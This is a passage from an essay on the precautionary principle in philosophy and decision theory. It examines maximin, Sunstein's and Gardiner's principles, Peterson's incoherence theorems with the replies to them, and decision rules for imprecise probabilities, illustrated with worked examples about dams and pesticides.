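The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower use of maximin in 2006. He borrowed his conditions from John Rawls, who had imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what their own place in it would be. Rawls thought that maximin was a sensible rule for such people. Gardiner argued that it is also sensible in environmental policy when these conditions hold, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them:

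1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where a homeowner pays a small premium to avoid the possibility of losing everything in a fire. The example meets every condition except the one about probabilities, since insurers know roughly how often houses burn down. People buy insurance anyway, which suggests that ignorance of the odds is not their reason for buying it.

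*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two possible foundations for the precautionary principle. One is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. The paper argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation. If that is right, a government has no reason to abandon precaution merely because scientists have estimated the probability of a catastrophe.

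Gardiner thinks his principle fits climate change, but only the condition about realism is easy to satisfy. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, so bad outcomes are a realistic possibility. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls a condition of this kind the "anti-paranoia requirement".

The condition about probabilities only partly holds. In 2021 the United Nations' climate panel judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would very likely warm the planet by 2 to 5 degrees Celsius. Nobody has comparably good figures for how many people would die at the upper end of that range, or for how fast the ice sheets might collapse.

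Sunstein denies that people care little about what they would give up. He says following maximin would almost certainly raise energy prices, and probably unemployment and poverty. Gardiner's condition may be close to true for a wealthy country that could cut emissions at a cost of a few percent of its income, but it is much less plausible for a country where many homes still have no electricity.

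The remaining condition requires that the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and unchecked warming could severely harm many millions of people. But the argument also assumes that the recommended option has an acceptable worst case. In Steel's summary of Gardiner's view, the precaution must ensure that the catastrophe is avoided. Even rapid cuts can't guarantee that, since some greenhouse gases persist for centuries. Maximin might still support the cuts because their worst case is less bad, but governments that gave up something they hardly value would no longer be assured of safety in return.

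Gardiner replies that people who disagree about climate policy are disagreeing about whether the principle's conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable. This is a fair defense of the principle, but it means the principle won't settle the dispute.

*There is no core to precaution* denies that Gardiner's principle matches our intuitions about the central cases of precaution, and argues that several practices from navigation, taken together, match them better. That may be a good reason not to call his principle the core of precaution, but it doesn't show that maximin is wrong when his conditions hold.

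### Does it apply only to easy cases?

Sunstein thinks the condition about gains risks making Gardiner's argument trivial, because people should obviously eliminate a danger of catastrophe if they give up essentially nothing by doing so. Steel adds that many decision rules agree in such cases, so these cases give little guidance for harder ones.

Suppose that a town lies below an old dam. Engineers can describe how the dam might fail but can't estimate the chance that it will. The town can keep the reservoir or drain it at a cost of *c*:

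| | Dam holds | Dam fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir | 0 | −100 |
| Drain the reservoir | −*c* | −*c* |

Maximin favors draining whenever *c* is below 100. Minimax regret favors it only when *c* is below 50, because the most the town could regret draining is *c* and the most it could regret keeping the water is 100 − *c*. Someone who treats the two outcomes as equally likely and maximizes expected utility would also drain only when *c* is below 50.

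If people use the reservoir only for boating, *c* might be 1, and all three rules favor draining it. If it supplies most of the town's water, *c* might be 60. Maximin still favors draining it, but the other two favor keeping the water. The rules' agreement when *c* is 1 is no reason to follow maximin when *c* is 60.

Sunstein drops the condition about gains and recommends following maximin even at a significant cost. This makes the principle less trivial, but he doesn't explain why maximin is better than minimax regret when *c* is 60. He has to rely on a judgment that the cost is not yet too high.

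A better defense of a principle limited to easy cases is that governments often get them wrong. Britain's failure in 1912 to require ventilation against asbestos nearly meets Gardiner's conditions, although ventilation would not have guaranteed anyone's safety. A principle that required officials to act only in such cases could have saved many lives.

### Losses that nothing can make up for

In a 2013 paper, Jonathan Aldred proposes extending Gardiner's principle to harder cases by interpreting its condition about gains in terms of incommensurable values. On this reading, some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them, so it is better to choose an option that is guaranteed to avoid them, even if its gains are small.

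The townspeople could therefore care a great deal about their water and still have reason to drain the reservoir. The table put the loss of the water and the destruction of the town on one scale, as 60 and 100. On Aldred's reading, the townspeople have a reason to reject that scale if they think no supply of water could compensate for the deaths. This is the best answer to the charge of triviality, because the principle now applies even when precaution requires a large sacrifice.

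This view is hard to hold about every risk of death. People drive to the shops although they might kill someone on the way, so they accept some chance of a terrible outcome for the sake of ordinary benefits. A defender could limit the claim to catastrophes, but would then have to explain why ordinary benefits can justify risking one death but not a million. One possible explanation is that a society can recover from scattered accidents but not from its own destruction.

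Aldred's reading also requires a safe option. Suppose that without the reservoir, the fire service couldn't stop a wildfire from destroying the town. Then both options risk the same loss. The claim that no gain can outweigh that loss doesn't help the town choose between them, so the town needs further information to decide.

### When the remedy may also be catastrophic

Lauren Hartzell-Nichols argues that there are many precautionary principles, each suited to particular circumstances. Her principle for catastrophic harm covers threats of severe harm to many millions of people. It requires appropriate precautions against such threats, which exclude any precaution that creates a further threat of catastrophe.

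In 2012 she applied this restriction to solar radiation management, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Solar radiation management is not an appropriate precaution against climate change if it could cause a catastrophe of its own, perhaps by disrupting the rains that millions of farmers depend on. She would still allow research into whether some form of it could be safe.

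The restriction works like Ahteensuu's clause about the side effects of precautions. It avoids contradiction, but it might leave governments with no permitted remedy if they waited until cutting emissions could no longer prevent the catastrophe. Sunstein's warning against steps that create their own catastrophic risks has the same result if officials treat it as a veto.

A defender could instead treat the principle as an instruction to compare the worst cases of all the options, including doing nothing. Suppose the worst case is 500 million deaths if governments do nothing and 100 million if they reflect sunlight. Maximin then favors reflecting sunlight, even though both options could be catastrophic. But if both could lead to extinction, their worst cases are equally bad and maximin can't rank them. Officials would have to consider which option was more likely to cause extinction, however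 poor their evidence.

Steel also has a more general objection to Hartzell-Nichols. He argues that if something makes all of her principles precautionary, there is a unified account after all, and that otherwise the name could apply to almost anything and treaties that invoke the principle would be empty. This argument seems hasty, because several rules can share a purpose, such as preventing harm before there is proof, even if no single formula covers them. A treaty can also specify which rule it means.

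### Are probabilities ever unknown?

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, following the statistician Leonard Savage. On their view, we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, since their choices among bets would reveal one. If so, nobody ever faces the uncertainty that Sunstein's principle requires.

But someone forced to bet can name odds without having evidence for them. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner tried to apply cost-benefit analysis to the danger that a particle accelerator might cause a catastrophe, and admitted that his assessment was partly arbitrary. Suppose we value the loss of humanity at $600 trillion. A probability of one in ten million gives an expected loss of $60 million, and a probability of one in a billion gives $600,000. If nobody has a reason to prefer one probability to the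 other, the analysis can support either accepting or rejecting an accelerator with benefits of $10 million.

Complete ignorance is rare, however. Sunstein suspects that the likelihood of a real catastrophe from global warming is low, and concludes that Posner was wrong to say nobody could assign it a probability. Yet he also says the Anti-Catastrophe Principle plausibly covers global warming. If he can already tell that the likelihood is low, his condition for applying the principle isn't strictly met.

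Gardiner's condition avoids this problem because it also covers extremely insecure estimates. But maximin does not use such estimates. If engineers know only that the chance of a dam failing is between 1% and 5%, maximin leads to the same choice as if they knew nothing about that chance, whereas rules that use a set of probabilities can take account of the range. Maximin is therefore easiest to defend where there is no basis for even a rough range.

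### What counts as a catastrophe

Sunstein gives extinction as an extreme case of catastrophe but sets no lower limit. Hartzell-Nichols's threshold of "many millions" is clearer, but it excludes some terrible events. It would not cover the starvation of 35,000 Zambians, which the World Health Organization feared, or the several hundred thousand deaths expected from asbestos in Europe.

The boundary matters a great deal because the decision method changes there. If one dam could kill slightly fewer people than the limit and another slightly more, officials who knew neither dam's probability of failure would have to use a best guess for the first and maximin for the second. They might leave the first reservoir full and drain the second at enormous cost, although the dangers were almost the same. Sunstein could make this change less abrupt by using margins of safety that grow with the possible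 damage.

Officials may also fail to recognize a catastrophe in advance. In 1912 the inspectors knew of some dozens of deaths from asbestos, not hundreds of thousands, so a rule confined to catastrophe would not have required them to act. Officials also have to consider all power plants together, as with small risks under a threshold, because no single plant will cause a climate catastrophe.

Economic losses are another difficulty. Halving living standards worldwide would kill many poor people and might well count as a catastrophe itself. Sunstein uses this case to show that maximin can be too demanding, but the case may have catastrophes on both sides.

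### Sunstein by his own standard

Sunstein complained that the strong precautionary principle gives no direction and that amended versions are hard to distinguish from ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. His own principle is coherent, at least if officials compare the worst cases of every option. It is also not trivial, because it can require a significant sacrifice before anyone knows the probability of the catastrophe.

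The Anti-Catastrophe Principle does less well at giving direction. Sunstein is confident about applying it only when the costs are very small, and doubtful when they are enormous. A cost-benefit analyst could reach the same verdicts. Suppose that an unchecked catastrophe would destroy everything people have. An analyst who thought it had a modest chance of happening would pay $2 million per country to prevent it. If she put the chance below one half and ignored future generations, she would refuse to halve everyone's living standards to prevent it. The principle could give distinctive advice about the costs in between, but Sunstein tells officials to use their judgment there.

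Sunstein's complaint about probability neglect also applies to his own proposal, since officials who follow maximin ignore how likely an outcome is. He can reply that under Knightian uncertainty they have no probability to ignore. That is a good reply when the probability really is unknown, but frightened officials may be too quick to assume so. Someone would need to check this before they applied the rule.

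The principle is therefore coherent, as Sunstein demands, but gives only part of the guidance he asks for. His practical advice on climate change, to take significant steps now and do more research, is easier to defend than his use of maximin. Option value can support the same policy if excessive emissions would be harder to undo than excessive caution.

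## Theorems against precaution as a decision rule

Limiting precaution to catastrophes helps against Sunstein's charge of incoherence but not against Martin Peterson's, which does not depend on the side effects of remedies. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) argued that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes. He proved two theorems, each showing that a precautionary rule for choosing between acts is inconsistent with certain other conditions that he thought any reasonable decision rule should meet.

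In his framework, an official chooses between acts such as spraying a pesticide and not spraying it. The outcome depends on the state of the world, which she does not know. Outcomes are ranked from best to worst and from most to least likely. Some are "fatal", which means only that they are bad enough to call for precaution, such as a better harvest together with 1,000 deaths a year. The theorems need only comparisons of likelihood, not numerical probabilities, but the percentages below make the arithmetic easier to follow.

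### When only the total chance counts

The simpler theorem concerns the principle that officials should prefer the act that is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and be indifferent between two acts that are equally likely to have one. Peterson contrasts this principle with a condition he calls covariance: other things being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better.

Both sound reasonable, but they conflict in a case like this one:

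| | State 1 (90%) | State 2 (8%) | State 3 (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act X | No deaths | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths |
| Act Y | No deaths | 1 million deaths | 1,000 deaths |

X and Y each have a 10% chance of a fatal outcome, so the principle requires officials to be indifferent between them. But the worse disaster has an 8% chance under Y and only a 2% chance under X, so covariance requires officials to prefer X.

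In symbols, let *F*(*X*) be the set of states in which act *X* has a fatal outcome. Write *X* ≻ *Y* if officials should prefer *X* to *Y*, and *X* ∼ *Y* if they should be indifferent. The principle is:

- If *F*(*Y*) is more likely than *F*(*X*), then *X* ≻ *Y*.
- If *F*(*X*) and *F*(*Y*) are equally likely, then *X* ∼ *Y*.

Let *a* be the outcome without deaths, *p* the lesser disaster and *q* the greater one. Then *X* = (*a*, *p*, *q*) and *Y* = (*a*, *q*, *p*). Both acts are fatal in states 2 and 3, so *X* ∼ *Y*. But *Y* has the worse outcome *q* in the more likely state. Swapping *p* and *q* turns *Y* into *X*, so *X* ≻ *Y* by covariance. This contradicts *X* ∼ *Y*.

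The problem comes from the clause about ties, which makes officials ignore how bad a fatal outcome is and what else the acts might achieve. They would have to be indifferent between two vaccines that are equally likely to kill, even if one works twice as often. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, generalises the theorem but grants that supporters of precaution may want to reject this clause.

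Without that clause, the conflict disappears. Officials could choose the act with the lowest total chance of a fatal outcome and break ties by expected utility. This rule would satisfy both covariance and the other clause, but it is extreme. Officials would have to choose a 9.9% chance of a million deaths over a 10% chance of 1,000, and forgo any benefit, however large, that came with even the slightest increase in the chance of a fatal outcome.

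### The weakest principle and the Archimedean condition

Peterson's other theorem uses a principle that avoids these faults. If one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, officials should prefer the other act, provided that:

- the two fatal outcomes are equally bad;
- neither is negligibly unlikely;
- the difference in likelihood is sufficient.

Peterson left "negligibly" and "sufficient" vague on purpose. He thought this sufficient-difference principle was "so weak that it cannot reasonably be refuted" by anyone who supports precaution.

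It conflicts with the Archimedean condition, which Peterson introduced for this proof. According to this condition, better ordinary prospects can make up for some added chance of catastrophe, and in Peterson's version they can do so exactly. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem illustrates it in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* with four outcomes, worth +10, +5, −5 and −10:

| | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
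|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act X | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |
| Act Y | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Acts X and Y both have an expected value of zero. Y is ten percentage points more likely than X to produce the worst outcome, but it is also ten points more likely to produce the best, which exactly offsets the added risk. Someone who accepts this exchange is indifferent between the two acts. Now suppose that −10 is the only fatal outcome and that ten points is a sufficient difference in its probability. The sufficient-difference principle then requires officials to prefer X.

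In symbols, let *ℓ*(*X*) be the likelihood that *X* is fatal. Let *ε* be the smallest likelihood that is not negligible, and *δ* the smallest difference that is sufficient. For equally bad fatal outcomes, the principle is:

if *ℓ*(*X*) ≥ *ε*, *ℓ*(*Y*) ≥ *ε* and *ℓ*(*Y*) − *ℓ*(*X*) ≥ *δ*, then *X* ≻ *Y*.

The Archimedean condition implies that some pairs of acts have *ℓ*(*Y*) > *ℓ*(*X*) but *X* ∼ *Y*. If the likelihoods differ by at least *δ*, as in the table, such a pair directly contradicts the principle. If officials accept only smaller differences, no single exchange contradicts the principle, but several in a row may add up to *δ*.

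Peterson also assumed that officials can rank all acts in one transitive order, and that they never prefer an act to one that does at least as well in every state. He found all these conditions reasonable and concluded that the precautionary principle had to be rejected.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of the proof but rejects its premises. Comparing acts by their outcomes requires knowing which outcomes are possible. Some writers think precaution matters most when nobody knows this, as with CFCs before anyone had considered their effect on the ozone layer. If they are right, the theorem leaves out the most interesting cases.

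Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, defended his argument against each objection. He replied to this one that the theorem assumes nothing about what officials know. The rankings only have to exist, and could be the ones officials would give with more information. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, accepted this for likelihoods but not for values, since some outcomes may remain impossible to compare however much people learn about them.

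The theorem's limited scope does little to support precaution as a decision rule, because an official who cannot list the outcomes cannot apply maximin either. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, adds that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule, precautionary or otherwise, for people who know that they may have overlooked some outcomes.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's formal version of the principle considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can try one of two methods. To add some numbers, suppose the first method kills the team in only one state of the world, which has a 20% chance of occurring. The second kills them in any of five states, each with a chance of about 8%, perhaps because a different device might explode in each one. Under Peterson's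 principle, the team should use the second method because 8% is less than 20%, even though its total chance of killing them is 40%.

Stefánsson replies that we should merge states if each act has the same outcome in all of them, which gives the right comparison of 40% with 20%. Boyer-Kassem had anticipated this reply and objected that the five explosions might differ in how bad they are, in which case it is unclear which of them to merge.

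This is a fair criticism of Peterson's wording, but it doesn't make the principle coherent. Stefánsson treats the sufficient-difference principle as a special case for decisions where each act has only one possible fatal outcome. A better principle could consider every fatal outcome and still give the same verdict in those simple cases, where the conflict with the Archimedean condition already arises. Boyer-Kassem conjectures that a rule covering several fatal outcomes would be coherent. Such a rule can be coherent only if it departs from Peterson's principle in the simple cases too, or if its supporters reject one of the other conditions.

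### Can benefits make up for a catastrophe?

Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to the Archimedean condition. Peterson himself describes the intuition behind precaution as the view that some outcomes are so bad that we should avoid them "even if the potential benefit of accepting such a risk is enormous". Anyone who believes this already denies that ordinary benefits can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe. The condition also seems to require a common scale for money, health and the environment, and Boyer-Kassem thinks it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another.

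In his reply, Peterson conceded that the intuition behind the Archimedean condition is "at odds with the precautionary principle". Boyer-Kassem considered this decisive, arguing that a supporter of precaution who rejects the condition is only "inconsistent with something she does not adhere to", and that whether to accept it depends on how she values different outcomes, not on whether she is rational.

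Steel made a narrower objection in his 2015 book. He accepts that his own account implies the sufficient-difference principle, so he has to reject another premise. Officials often have only rough categories, such as "excellent", "good", "poor" and "catastrophic" for outcomes, and "strong", "some" and "minimal" for evidence. Steel thinks it would be arbitrary to say how much more evidence of catastrophe would precisely offset better evidence of an excellent outcome, because nobody has the numbers needed to work it out.

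He is right about "precisely", but the theorem also holds under Stefánsson's weaker condition, on which better ordinary prospects can *at least* make up for some added chance of catastrophe. A worker may be unable to say what pay rise would exactly compensate her for a longer commute, yet be sure that doubling her salary would more than compensate for one extra minute. Similarly, an official with only rough categories might be sure that some small added danger is worth accepting for a very large benefit. Stefánsson's example was research on artificial intelligence, which he said most people happily endorsed despite warnings of catastrophe, because of benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses.

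The weaker condition also allows for values that have no exact exchange rate. Stefánsson imagines measuring the freedom and pleasure in a life, each on a scale from 1 to 10. There might be no fact about whether a life with 4 units of pleasure and 6 of freedom is better than one with 6 of pleasure and 4 of freedom. But a life with 10 units of pleasure and 2 of freedom could be at least as good as one with 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom.

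### Small differences that add up

With this weaker condition, Stefánsson proves that the sufficient-difference principle violates transitivity, the requirement that if *Z* is at least as good as *Y*, and *Y* is at least as good as *X*, then *Z* is at least as good as *X*.

Suppose that a sufficient difference is one percentage point, and that farmers might use a chemical in three amounts. Each increase raises the chance of an environmental catastrophe by 0.4 points and improves the harvest enough to make up for it:

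| Amount used | Chance of catastrophe | Verdict on the increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | |
| Low | 1.4% | Better than none |
| Medium | 1.8% | Better than low |
| High | 2.2% | Better than medium |

The sufficient-difference principle does not rule out any of these steps, because each difference is less than one point. By transitivity, the high amount is better than none. But they differ by 1.2 points, so the principle requires officials to prefer none to the high amount.

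If officials keep all these judgments, every option in the table is worse than some other, so they cannot follow a rule that requires choosing an option no other option beats. An official might also agree to move from none to low, then to medium, then to high, then pay to return to none, and be willing to start again. A few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, doubt that "better than" has to be transitive, but wanting to keep a rule about pesticides would be a poor reason to adopt that view.

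The proof assumes that the chance of catastrophe can keep rising until the total difference is large enough. Stefánsson thinks supporters of precaution have to grant this, since otherwise their principle would never apply. The proof also assumes that an acceptable exchange is available at every step, which is more doubtful. An official might accept the low and medium amounts but refuse any higher amount, however large the harvest.

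She could do this consistently by dividing the chance of catastrophe into bands, from 1% up to 2%, from 2% up to 3%, and so on. She would always prefer an act in a lower band and weigh costs and benefits only between acts in the same band. Two acts whose chances of catastrophe differ by a full percentage point are always in different bands, so she would satisfy the sufficient-difference principle, and her preferences would be transitive. But no benefit could justify going from 1.99% to 2.01%, even though a modest one might justify going from 1.01% to 1.99%. She would no longer be ignoring small differences, and each boundary would work as a threshold.

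### Thresholds and separate decisions

Stefánsson's other theorem is about a threshold principle. Under this principle, if two acts could lead to equally bad catastrophes and only one has a chance of catastrophe above the threshold, officials should prefer the other. It is independent of the sufficient-difference principle. With a threshold of 1%, officials should prefer a 0.99% chance to a 1.01% chance, even though the difference may be too small to count as sufficient. The threshold principle doesn't require them to prefer a 2% chance to a 5% chance, since both are above the threshold. A supporter of thresholds could therefore reject the sufficient-difference principle, so Peterson was wrong to think that no advocate of precaution reasonably could.

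The threshold principle is compatible with transitivity. To avoid an immediate contradiction, Stefánsson weakens the Archimedean condition again, so that it doesn't apply to acts exactly at the threshold. He then shows that the principle violates what he calls sub-alternative dominance. This condition says that if we can divide two policies into matching parts, and each part of the first is at least as good as the matching part of the second, then the first policy is at least as good overall.

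For instance, someone who prefers Boston to Miami in every season should prefer to live in Boston. The condition applies only if the parts don't change one another's value or likelihood. A person might reasonably prefer to have a few drinks on any given evening but not on every evening, because the harm from drinking one night depends on whether they drink on the others.

Two chemicals are enough to show the conflict. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the two risks are independent:

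| | Chance of catastrophe if banned | Chance if approved |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical A | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Chemical B | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Both | About 0.4% | About 1.2% |

If each chemical's benefits make up for the extra 0.4 points, approving it is at least as good as banning it. Sub-alternative dominance then implies that approving both is at least as good as banning both. But approving both takes the total above 1%, so the threshold principle requires officials to prefer banning both.

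The same thing happened with the hundred permits. The theorem also implies that moving the threshold won't remove the problem, and neither will showing that the chemicals don't interact. A threshold that varied enough from case to case could avoid it, but Stefánsson doubts that such a rule would be coherent or useful. The sufficient-difference principle also violates the condition, because differences too small to matter for each chemical can be large enough to matter when combined.

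Stefánsson raises a practical objection to this rather than calling it a contradiction. He argues that a regulator cannot safely decide about each chemical when a farmer applies to use it. She would have to consider together every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval, which is impossible.

That overstates the difficulty, because people live with such limits all the time. A family might be able to afford any one of several holidays but not all of them, and nobody thinks that makes a budget irrational. The regulator can set a total and divide it up, as she could with the permits. The more serious problem is that her decision about one chemical will depend on what she has already approved. If she approves A first, she may have to refuse B even though B would do more good, unless she withdraws her approval of A.

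### Stewart's generalisation

Boyer-Kassem had doubted that Peterson's result could extend to incomparable outcomes. Stewart extends it by replacing preferences with a choice function, which takes a list of options and returns the acceptable ones. He writes *C*({*X*, *Y*}) for the acceptable options when the choice is between *X* and *Y*. The function must return at least one option, but it need not come from a ranking. If it returns both *X* and *Y*, they may be equally good, or there may be no fact about which is better.

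A town might have to choose among three sites for a waste plant. The sites rank X, Y, Z from best to worst for health, and Z, Y, X for jobs. If neither value takes priority, the town might accept X and Z, which are each best in one respect, and reject Y, which is best in neither. Peterson tentatively suggested in 2017 that if two options are incomparable and one is permissible, so is the other. Y would then be permissible too, because the town can't compare it with X. Stewart's theorems hold for every choice function, so they don't depend on Peterson's suggestion or on any other rule for incomparable options.

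He also drops the assumption that officials can compare every pair of likelihoods, although the conflicts still arise only for pairs they can compare. For the acts with 1,000 and 1 million deaths, the principle with the clause about ties gives *C*({*X*, *Y*}) = {*X*, *Y*}, and covariance gives *C*({*X*, *Y*}) = {*X*}. The contradiction is the same, but the proof no longer requires Peterson's assumptions about ordering and dominance.

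His version of the other theorem is even shorter. Take two acts, each with one possible catastrophe, where *Y* is sufficiently more likely than *X* to cause it and neither chance is negligible. The two premises are:

- Precaution: for every such pair, *Y* is not in *C*({*X*, *Y*}).
- The Archimedean condition: for at least one such pair, *Y* is in *C*({*X*, *Y*}).

Stewart's Archimedean condition also requires the two acts to have the same possible outcomes. Put simply, the premises are that officials must never accept a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe and that they may sometimes accept one. These premises contradict each other only because one is a general rule and the other asserts an exception to it.

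The theorem shows that officials must choose between two commitments, not that precaution is incoherent. A pacifist who thinks war is never justified disagrees with people who think it sometimes is, but she would contradict herself only if she also agreed with them. Peterson's title claims more than he or Stewart has proved. Stewart similarly describes the result as a conflict between trade-off reasoning and precautionary reasoning, and he does not claim that Peterson is right on every point.

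Stewart's result is still useful because it shows that incommensurable values do not support precaution in the way its defenders hoped. If there is no fact about whether a large benefit makes up for a greater chance of catastrophe, the dangerous act is not worse than the safe one, and officials may choose either. To forbid the dangerous act, a defender must say that avoiding the catastrophe takes priority over the benefit, which is a definite and demanding comparison. Boyer-Kassem sometimes seems to mean this when he calls fatal and nonfatal outcomes incommensurable, as does Aldred when he says that no potential gain can outweigh certain losses.

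Stewart's Archimedean condition is also easier to reject than Stefánsson's in one respect. An official can hold that no benefit justifies a large enough increase in danger and still accept small increases. Stefánsson's theorem shows that she must then either refuse even small increases at some point or give up transitivity.

### What each defender gives up

Boyer-Kassem rejects the Archimedean condition. One way to do so consistently is to use lexical utilities, which rank avoiding catastrophe above every other good. How plausible this ranking is depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose it means any accident that kills ten people, and a bridge to an island has a 3% chance of such an accident over its lifetime, compared with 1% for the existing ferry. If a difference of two percentage points is large enough to count, officials must refuse the bridge no matter how much easier it would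 make the islanders' lives. Few people would accept that. If only human extinction counts as a catastrophe, this ranking is much easier to defend, but the principle no longer applies to most of the cases people wanted it for.

Steel is in a harder position. He told Stefánsson that he takes the theorems to show which principles of standard decision theory supporters of precaution must reject. But according to Stefánsson, he also accepts some trade-offs between benefits and the chance of catastrophe. If he allows them at every level of danger, he has to give up transitivity or the sufficient-difference principle. He would do better to allow them only up to a limit, and accept that the limit will sometimes forbid a small increase in danger that would bring a large benefit.

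Supporters of thresholds give up sub-alternative dominance, so they can no longer assess policies one at a time. This seems to be the smallest concession available to anyone who wants a strict rule, provided someone can keep track of the total danger.

Gardiner and Sunstein avoid the theorems in a different way. They use maximin, which ignores likelihoods and so does not imply the sufficient-difference principle. They reserve it for cases without reliable probabilities, but even then officials can often tell which of two acts is more dangerous. In one of Stefánsson's examples, officials judge that reflecting sunlight into space would make a global warming catastrophe less likely, though they can't say by how much. An official who followed maximin would have to ignore that judgment whenever the worst case stayed the same. Stefánsson thinks people can almost always compare some likelihoods,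 and if he is right, following maximin will nearly always mean ignoring some useful information.

Sachs can accept every condition in the theorems except the sufficient-difference principle, because his presumption in favour of regulation already allows exceptions for products whose benefits exceed their costs. His principle will therefore often give the same result as cost-benefit analysis once the evidence is complete. It differs mainly when evidence is missing, because a company cannot go ahead until it has supplied it.

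## Formal models of precaution

In most disputes about precaution, officials know too little to give every outcome an exact probability, but they know more than maximin takes into account. Decision theorists have developed several rules for such cases, as well as rules that are cautious even when the probabilities are exact.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and a player can win $90 by betting on its colour. She has two choices to make:

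- a bet on red or a bet on black;
- a bet on "red or yellow" or a bet on "black or yellow".

Many people bet on red rather than black, and then on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". Both times they know the odds of the bet they choose (30 in 90 and 60 in 90) but not of the one they reject. No single set of probabilities can justify both choices. Someone who prefers red to black must think red is more likely. Adding yellow to both bets raises their chances equally, so she should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

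These choices show ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse regulator might keep an old solvent with a well-measured danger instead of approving a new one that is probably safer but little studied.

### Go or hold

Suppose that a government can approve a new pesticide ("Go") or hold it back ("Hold"). Hold is worth 40 for certain. Go is worth 100 unless the pesticide causes a catastrophe, which counts as −1,000. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, the expected utility of Go is

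100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 100 − 1,100*p*.

Scientists agree that *p* is between 0.01 and 0.10 but cannot narrow the range further. The expected utility of Go is therefore between −10 and 89. At least four decision rules can be applied to this range.

Gamma-maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected utility. The minimum is −10 for Go and 40 for Hold, so the government chooses Hold.

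E-admissibility, a rule championed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one of the admissible probabilities. Go is best if *p* is 0.01, and Hold is best if *p* is 0.10, so the government may do either. Critics find this too permissive. Levi and others therefore added a second step, which applies Gamma-maximin to the E-admissible options. Stewart recommends this combination as a way to reconcile precaution with trade-offs. Here both options pass the first step, and Gamma-maximin then favours Hold.

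A weighted mix, often named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives weight *w* to an option's lowest expected utility and 1 − *w* to its highest. Go scores 89 − 99*w*, which is more than 40 if *w* is below about 0.49.

The results change if scientists can rule out any *p* above 0.05, because the lowest expected utility of Go is then 45:

| Rule | *p* between 0.01 and 0.10 | *p* between 0.01 and 0.05 |
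|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Hold | Go |
| E-admissibility | Either | Go |
| E-admissibility, then Gamma-maximin | Hold | Go |
| Weighted mix | Go if *w* is below about 0.49 | Go |

Go is better than Hold whenever *p* is below 60/1,100, or about 5.5%. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether the upper bound is above that figure, and much less on the lower bound. If scientists ruled out any *p* below 0.04 but still allowed 0.10, only the weighted mix could give a different answer.

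Gamma-maximin is the same as maximising expected utility when the range shrinks to a single probability, and the same as maximin when *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. Officials who follow it therefore don't have to change methods suddenly when scientists learn something about the odds, as they would under Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle. For the town below the old dam, maximin favoured draining the reservoir at any cost below 100. If engineers put the chance of failure between 1% and 5%, the lowest expected utility of keeping the water is −5, so Gamma-maximin favours draining the reservoir only if that costs less than 5.

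Stewart also suggests using the rule to define "sufficiently", the vague word in Peterson's sufficient-difference principle. One act would be sufficiently more likely than another to cause a catastrophe if it is more likely to do so and its lowest expected utility is lower. By this definition, Go is sufficiently more dangerous than Hold when *p* could be as high as 0.10, but not when it can be at most 0.05. This makes the principle precise, but it also lets benefits help determine which differences in danger count, which many supporters of precaution wanted to avoid.

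### Who chooses the range

If the upper bound determines the decision, whoever sets it has great power. Suppose nine advisers put *p* at 0.05 or less and a tenth puts it at 0.10. If the range includes every adviser's estimate, the tenth alone can stop the pesticide under Gamma-maximin, but if it includes only the majority's estimates, the government approves the pesticide. Critics can therefore object that the range is arbitrary and that the calculation only makes it look rigorous.

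This is a serious problem, but using a single probability doesn't solve it. An analyst who has to choose one figure between 0.01 and 0.10 can also get either answer, and her report may not show that she had a choice. With a range, people can see which estimates support holding the pesticide back and examine the evidence for them. The government could require each estimate to meet a minimum grade of evidence. Stefánsson notes that people can base judgments of likelihood on incomplete models, some data, general theories and expert opinion, so the tenth adviser should have to explain which of these supports his figure.

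The weighted mix is less sensitive to one pessimist. With a weight of 0.3 on the lowest expected utility, the government would approve the pesticide until the upper bound passed about 16%. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* similarly shows how a principle can give extra weight to the worst case without ignoring the others. But someone has to choose the weight, and scientists can't discover it by studying the pesticide.

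### Refusing free information

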